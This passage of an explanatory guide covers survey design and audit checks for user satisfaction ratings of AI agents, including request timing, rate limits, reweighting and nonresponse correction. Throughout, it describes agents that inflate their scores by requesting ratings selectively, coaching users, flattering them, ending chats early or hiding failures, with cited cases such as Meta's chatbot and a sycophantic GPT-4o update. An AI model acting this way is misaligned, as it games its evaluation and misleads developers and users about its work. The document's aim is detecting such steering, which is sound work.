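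The plan should also cover answers given suspiciously fast. Hosseinkashi and colleagues kept only surveys that took more than four seconds to complete. This reduced the share of people who gave five stars to both questions by 14 percentage points, which suggests that many perfect scores came from people who just wanted to dismiss the survey.

Discarding fast answers could make a score too low, because someone who thought the meeting went well can tap five stars twice in three seconds, while a person with a complaint may need longer to decide how bad it was. It can also remove many ratings. The study's filters together removed 39% of the ratings from five outside companies, and the limit on meeting length accounted for only about 1%. A cautious developer would report the score with and without the fast answers.

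### Step 6: Limit how often each person is asked

Apple and Google cap how often an app can show their rating prompts, and a developer's own survey needs a similar limit. The limit keeps users from being pestered, prevents a few frequent users from dominating the score, and seems to improve the answers.

In a two-week experiment with 4,600 users, Hosseinkashi and colleagues surveyed three groups after 1%, 5% and 15% of meetings respectively, with no minimum gap between surveys. They surveyed a fourth group after 15% of meetings, but waited at least seven days before surveying the same person again. The fourth group gave the fewest perfect scores. Frequent surveys without a gap could make the ratings more skewed.

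In a separate comparison of people who had seen the survey about equally often, perfect scores fell by 1.6% once seven days had passed since the last survey. This change is small, and much smaller than the one from removing fast answers. The researchers still chose a 10% chance of showing the survey per meeting, with a seven-day gap between surveys, which is a sensible starting point for other software.

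A minimum gap between requests means that frequent users are sampled after a smaller share of their sessions. At a 10% chance per session, someone with one session a week will get a request after about 10% of them. Someone with 20 sessions a week will get one after only about 3%, because each request rules out that person's next 20 sessions. The system should record these lower chances so that the developer can correct for them. CMS has a similar problem with patients who are hospitalized repeatedly, and it allows only one of their stays per month into the sample.

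The gap between requests can also make them predictable. An agent that knew a user had received a request yesterday would know that today's conversation would not be rated, so the agent should not be able to see the dates of past requests.

### Ending early and flattering everyone

An agent can follow all six steps and still raise its score without doing better work. It can praise every user's ideas, start with the easiest task or end the conversation before anything goes wrong. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye early without any control over rating requests. When an agent uses these tactics, users give honest answers about a conversation that it has arranged to please them.

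Starting the delay at the first message helps a little when an agent ends conversations early, because users will often have discovered any remaining problem by the time the request arrives. Flattery is harder to counter, since its effect may outlast any reasonable delay. The developer also needs a measure that doesn't depend on how the user feels, such as whether the code ran, the refund arrived or the user had to come back with the same problem. If the result takes weeks to appear, it also helps to ask for a second rating once it does, as UK government guidance recommends for benefit claims.

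### The case for success moments

Asking at random can interrupt users, whereas a request just after someone finishes a task interrupts nothing. People may also be more willing to answer then, as the makers of 7 Minute Workout seem to have found. Hosseinkashi and colleagues found that people whose next meeting began within five minutes were slightly less likely to respond and gave lower ratings when they did. Skipping busy people would therefore be considerate, but it would also raise the score.

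A developer can avoid most interruptions without waiting for the task to succeed. The system picks a session at random, then waits for a natural pause, such as the user closing the document or doing nothing for two minutes. Users who give up in frustration reach such a pause too. If none comes within a day, the system can email the request instead, so the session stays in the sample.

Some developers will still want to request ratings after users complete a task, for instance for an app store page where competitors do the same. They can reasonably display these ratings if they include a note explaining when the requests are made and store the ratings apart from the random sample. Without the note, customers could mistake the score for the opinion of users in general.

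Such ratings shouldn't determine anyone's pay or enter an agent's training data, because both uses reward producing success moments rather than doing good work. Developers also shouldn't use them to choose which version of an agent to release. OpenAI approved its sycophantic GPT-4o update partly because users in a small live test seemed to like it. A developer who always released the version with the highest displayed score would select for the same habits as training on the ratings would, only more slowly.

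## Checking whether a score has been steered

To check a satisfaction score, an auditor needs a record of every conversation the assistant had, including those in which it didn't ask for a rating. Assistant A from the earlier example solved 700 of 1,000 problems, asked for a rating after every success and a tenth of the failures, and scored 4.51 instead of 3.94. Its 730 ratings look ordinary on their own, so an auditor can detect the steering only by examining the 270 conversations without a request.

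Training or a badly chosen rule can steer a score unintentionally, so the checks below concern only the score, not anyone's motives.

### Request rates after successes and failures

The auditor first divides the conversations into successes and failures and counts how many of each led to a request. Assistant A asks after 100% of successes and 10% of failures. This gap is clear without a statistical test, but smaller gaps require one. If a developer asks after a random 10% of conversations, as it claims, 300 failures should lead to about 30 requests, and the number would fall between 20 and 40 in about 95% of audits. It would be 12 or fewer in less than one audit in a thousand.

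A limit on how often each person is asked for a rating can create a gap without anyone intending to steer the score. Someone with an unsolved problem may come back three times in a week, and the limit then blocks requests in the later conversations, which are mostly failures. The auditor should therefore compare only conversations in which the rules allowed a request. A crash can also stop a pop-up from appearing, so the log should record both which conversations the system selected for a request and which users saw it.

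The auditor should start from the raw messages, in case the agent has made its failures invalid, as Composer did. The auditor should then judge success by something the agent doesn't control, such as whether the code passed its tests.

Errors in those judgements tend to hide steering. If the auditor misclassifies a fifth of A's successes and a fifth of its failures, the request rate appears to be 91% after successes and 43% after failures, when the true rates are 100% and 10%.

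### A small random sample

The next check is to send the usual request to a random sample of users and compare their ratings with the published score. If the agent has been choosing favourable moments, the random sample will score lower. This works even when the auditor can't tell successes from failures.

The sample can be small if steering has changed the score a lot. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, the average of 100 replies has a standard error of 0.12, so A's excess of 0.57 stars would be easy to detect. At a 15% response rate, getting 100 replies takes about 670 requests.

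The two scores may differ because of the format of the request rather than the agent's choices. If the agent asks in the chat and the auditor asks by email a day later, the channel and the delay differ as well as the selection. The auditor should copy the usual wording, scale and delay, and compare ratings from the same weeks and the same version of the agent.

The scores can agree closely even when the agent has steered both upward, for example by flattering every user or telling every user that four stars is a failing grade.

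### Jumps at a usage threshold

An auditor can sometimes use the ratings alone to find an undisclosed rule for when users are asked to rate, as Chen and colleagues did with Steam's prompt at three hours of play. The auditor plots the number of ratings against how long each person had used the product, or how many messages they had sent, and looks for a sudden rise.

A free trial that ends at the same point could also cause a rise, because people often form an opinion when they decide whether to pay. Dates help separate the two explanations, since a trial that had existed all along would have produced a jump before the prompt launched too. On Steam, Chen and colleagues found that the ratio of reviews just above three hours to reviews just below stayed between 0.91 and 1.06 in every month from January 2018 to September 2019. By December 2019, after the prompt launched, the ratio was 5.54.

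A jump shows that a prompt exists, but not how much the prompt distorts the score. The distortion depends on how many people quit before reaching the threshold and what they thought of the game. Chen and colleagues could see playing time only for people who wrote reviews, but an auditor with the developer's logs can count everyone who quit early and ask some of them for a rating.

### Transcripts

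To look for coaching, the auditor can search the transcripts for words about ratings, as in step 4 of the previous section, then read a random sample of the matches without seeing the scores. Many matches will be unrelated to coaching, since users ask about four-star hotels and want help writing surveys. The auditor is checking whether the agent brought up its own rating, and whether it did so more often when the conversation was going badly.

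A word search misses subtler appeals for sympathy, so the auditor should also read a random sample of conversations, especially ones where the user gave five stars to a failed task.

Needless farewells are harder to recognise, because a goodbye is normal when the user is leaving. The auditor can count the farewells that follow a message with no sign of leaving, and note how often the user then continues the conversation. Comparing versions of the agent also helps, as it did with Meta's heart reactions. Randomly assigning users to versions makes it unlikely that a newer version has more farewells just because it attracted more people with quick questions.

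If the system waits until conversations end and then randomly picks which ones get a rating request, the agent should behave the same way in the conversations it picks and the ones it doesn't. Suppose the agent admits mistakes in 8% of the conversations without a request and 3% of those with one. If that gap is too large to be chance, either the agent can predict the requests or the system isn't choosing at random. The auditor should expect a few chance differences when the numbers are small or when making dozens of comparisons.

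### Repeat contacts, refunds and continued use

An agent that pleases users without helping them can pass all the checks so far. The auditor can look for this by comparing ratings with what users did afterwards. If the average rating rises from 4.0 to 4.4 but the share of users who come back with the same problem doesn't change, the ratings may have improved more than the agent's work.

That pattern can also arise without steering. The agent may have received harder problems, or become clearer and more patient, which users can reasonably value even if it solves no more of their problems. Refunds can rise because the company made them easier to get. Comparing similar tasks and randomly assigning users to the old or new version rule out most of these explanations.

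Continued use is an especially ambiguous sign of satisfaction. People return to a product because they like it, because their employer requires it or because the last answer didn't work. Returning with a new task is a better sign than returning with the same one. A drop in use can still be a useful warning, as it was with Meta's V12.

It also helps to check whether a high rating still means what it used to. If 5% of five-star conversations once led to a repeat contact and 15% now do, users may have become more generous, or the agent may be pressing them for high ratings or hiding failures until after they rate it. Reading the transcripts of those repeat contacts is the obvious next step.

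### Reweighting by request probability

If the log contains the request probability for each conversation, the auditor can often repair the score by weighting each rating by one over that probability, as in the hospital example. Suppose Assistant A's software asked after every success and after a randomly chosen tenth of the failures. A rating after a success then has a weight of 1, and a rating after a failure has a weight of 10, because it represents ten failed conversations:

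Weighted average = (700 × 1 × 4.6 + 30 × 10 × 2.4) / (700 × 1 + 30 × 10) = 3.94

This is the true average, but it rests heavily on the 30 ratings that followed failures. If one of those users taps five stars instead of one, the weighted average rises by 0.04, ten times as much as it would after a success. A standard rule of thumb measures the loss of precision:

Effective number of ratings = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (700 × 1² + 30 × 10²) ≈ 270

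The 730 replies therefore contain about as much information as 270 equally weighted replies. If ratings vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of one star, the margin of error is about 0.12 stars, compared with 0.07 for 730 equally weighted replies.

Weighting can't correct the score if A never asks for a rating after a failure, because the request probability is then zero and there are no ratings to weight. The auditor knows only that the 300 missing ratings lie between one and five stars, so the true average is somewhere between 3.52 and 4.72. Asking even a few randomly chosen users for ratings after failures would narrow that range a great deal.

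The probabilities must also describe how the system actually chose whom to ask. Suppose A asked after 30 of the 300 failures but picked the friendliest users, who gave 3.4 stars instead of 2.4. Giving their ratings a weight of 10 would then produce an average of 4.24. Reconstructing the probabilities from imperfect labels is also unreliable. The labelling errors described earlier made the request rates appear to be 91% and 43%, and reweighting by those rates lowers the score only from 4.51 to 4.46.

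### What the weights leave uncorrected

Reweighting changes how much each rating counts, but not the rating itself. If A pleads with its disappointed users and they give 4.4 stars instead of 2.4, the weighted average is 4.54. The weighted sample has the right proportion of disappointed users, but their ratings are still inflated. To correct for coaching, the auditor needs ratings from users the agent didn't coach.

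Weighting by request probability doesn't correct for users who ignore the request, either. Suppose everyone asked after a success replies, but only 15 of the 30 users asked after a failure do. The weighted average is then 4.21. The auditor can double the weight of those 15 replies, which brings the average back to 3.94, but this assumes that the 15 users who didn't reply would have given the same ratings. If the angriest users were among those who didn't reply, the corrected score is still too high.

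The share of customers who leave no rating can be a clue that a score has been steered. Chicago Booth's *Making bid for more accurate eBay seller profiles* describes a measure by Nosko and Tadelis that divides a seller's positive ratings by all transactions, including those without feedback. Two sellers who each have 99 positive ratings and one negative both score 99% by the usual method. If one had 120 transactions and the other 150, the new measure gives them 82.5% and 66%. A low figure may only mean that a seller's buyers rarely leave feedback, so the comparison is fair only between similar sellers.

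The kind of customer who leaves no rating can vary between products. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) cites research on Airbnb in which getting more guests to write reviews produced more negative ones, which suggests that unhappy guests had been keeping quiet. In Karaman's hotel data, very dissatisfied guests were the most likely to post without a request. An auditor therefore can't reuse a correction from another product and has to measure who stays silent on the one being audited.

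### Learning about people who don't answer

One way to test whether users' opinions affect their decision to reply is to randomly vary something that changes how many people reply but should not change their opinions, such as a reminder or a prize. If the groups then give different average scores, the decision to reply depends on the score a user would give.

Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, tested this with a survey of 10,000 randomly chosen Norwegian adults about how the spring 2020 lockdown affected their work. The national statistics agency randomly assigned each person a chance, from zero to 10%, of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 for taking part. Among those invited online, 45.7% completed the survey when they had no chance of a prize, and 51.6% did so when they had a 7% or 10% chance. Of the respondents in the first group, 7.5% said they had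 applied for unemployment benefits since the lockdown, compared with 10.4% in the second. Since the groups were assigned at random, the prize must have drawn in people with different experiences.

The agency also had official records for everyone, so the researchers could check the survey's estimates against them. Replies from the group with the better chances of a prize gave an employment rate of 58% after the lockdown, about 8 percentage points too high. More replies did not mean less bias. The survey's estimate of the population's average earnings before the lockdown was 18% too high without a prize and 30% too high with the better chances.

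Reweighting by age, gender, schooling and immigration status didn't solve the problem, and in the group with the better chance of a prize it raised the error in the rate of job loss from 2.1 percentage points to 4.6. An auditor who fills in missing ratings from "similar" conversations takes the same risk, because the conversations may differ in ways the log doesn't record.

*Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb, 2026) uses ordinary reminders instead of prizes. The method needs a record of every request and reply for each person, including those who never answered.

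An invented example gives the idea. A developer asks 100 users for a rating, and 40 reply with an average of 4.5. After a reminder, 60 have replied and the average is 4.2. The 20 late repliers must have averaged:

(60 × 4.2 − 40 × 4.5) / 20 = 3.6

The auditor then assumes that satisfaction keeps falling at the same rate among people who are even more reluctant to reply. On a straight line through the two groups, the 40 who never answered would average 2.7, and the average for all 100 would be 3.6 instead of 4.2. Harris and colleagues fit a curve based on the normal distribution rather than a straight line, but their method also relies on a guess about people who never replied.

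They applied it to a survey at the University of Wisconsin–Madison that asked students whether they intended to pursue a career in entrepreneurship. Students received up to seven requests a term, and about 15% replied. Among those who replied, the share of men who said yes was 20.2 percentage points higher than the share of women. The correction reduced the gap to 18.3 points, a change that could easily be due to chance, and raised the standard error from 0.5 points to 2.5. A simpler version of the model, which used only the first two requests and no information about the students, put the gap at 12 points, so with 85% of students not replying, the estimate depended heavily on the choice of model.

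The Norwegian survey provides a harder test because the true answers are known. Harris and colleagues reconstructed its data from published averages and used only the reminders. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value for five of six measures, while the uncorrected averages were significantly wrong on all six. The exception was job loss, which early and late respondents both reported at a rate of 3%. With no trend to extend, the method estimated 2.6%, but the true figure was 9.1%. Harris and colleagues recommend particular caution with rare or unpleasant outcomes, and a one-star experience fits that description.

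Reminders and prizes can also reach different people. Dutz and colleagues distinguished people who saw the invitation and declined from those who never saw it, and found that the two groups differed from respondents in opposite directions. A prize may persuade the first group, while a reminder gives the second another chance to notice the survey. Their correction uses both prizes and reminders, and came closer to the truth than the existing methods they tried. A developer who can afford only a few prizes can still randomise who is offered one. According to a summary of the study by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, this need not cost more than offering incentives in the usual way.

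Sometimes too few people respond for any of this to help much. In a survey of researchers described in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), an incentive and two reminders raised the response rate from 1.9% to only about 4.5%.

The reminder method also needs opinions to stay the same between requests. A user who rates some code on Monday may like it, while one who replies to a reminder on Friday may have discovered that it doesn't work. That discovery would appear in the results as a difference between prompt and reluctant users. Asking about a fixed fact, such as whether the code ran the first time, reduces the problem. The agent must not influence who gets a reminder, and the reminder must not affect the rating. Harris and colleagues note that their correction can make inaccurate answers representative without making them true, so it doesn't correct for coaching.

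### Which check to use

| Kind of steering | Check that best detects it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asking less often after failures | Compare request rates after successes and failures | Every conversation, every request and an independent measure of success |
| Keeping failures out of the sample | Recount qualifying conversations from the raw messages | Unfiltered logs, including invalid and abandoned tasks |
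| Choosing favourable moments | Compare the score with a random sample | Ratings from random requests with the usual wording and delay |
| Asking only people who stayed | Look for a jump in ratings at a usage threshold | Usage at the time of each rating, and a count of users who left earlier |
| Coaching | Search and read transcripts | Full text of conversations and requests |
| Ending conversations early | Count farewells that the user didn't prompt | Transcripts from several versions, ideally with random assignment |
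| Flattering users or hiding failures | Compare ratings with later outcomes | Repeat contacts, refunds and continued use, linked to each conversation |
| Discouraging unhappy users from replying | Compare replies across randomised reminders or incentives | Dates of every request and reply, including for people who never answered |
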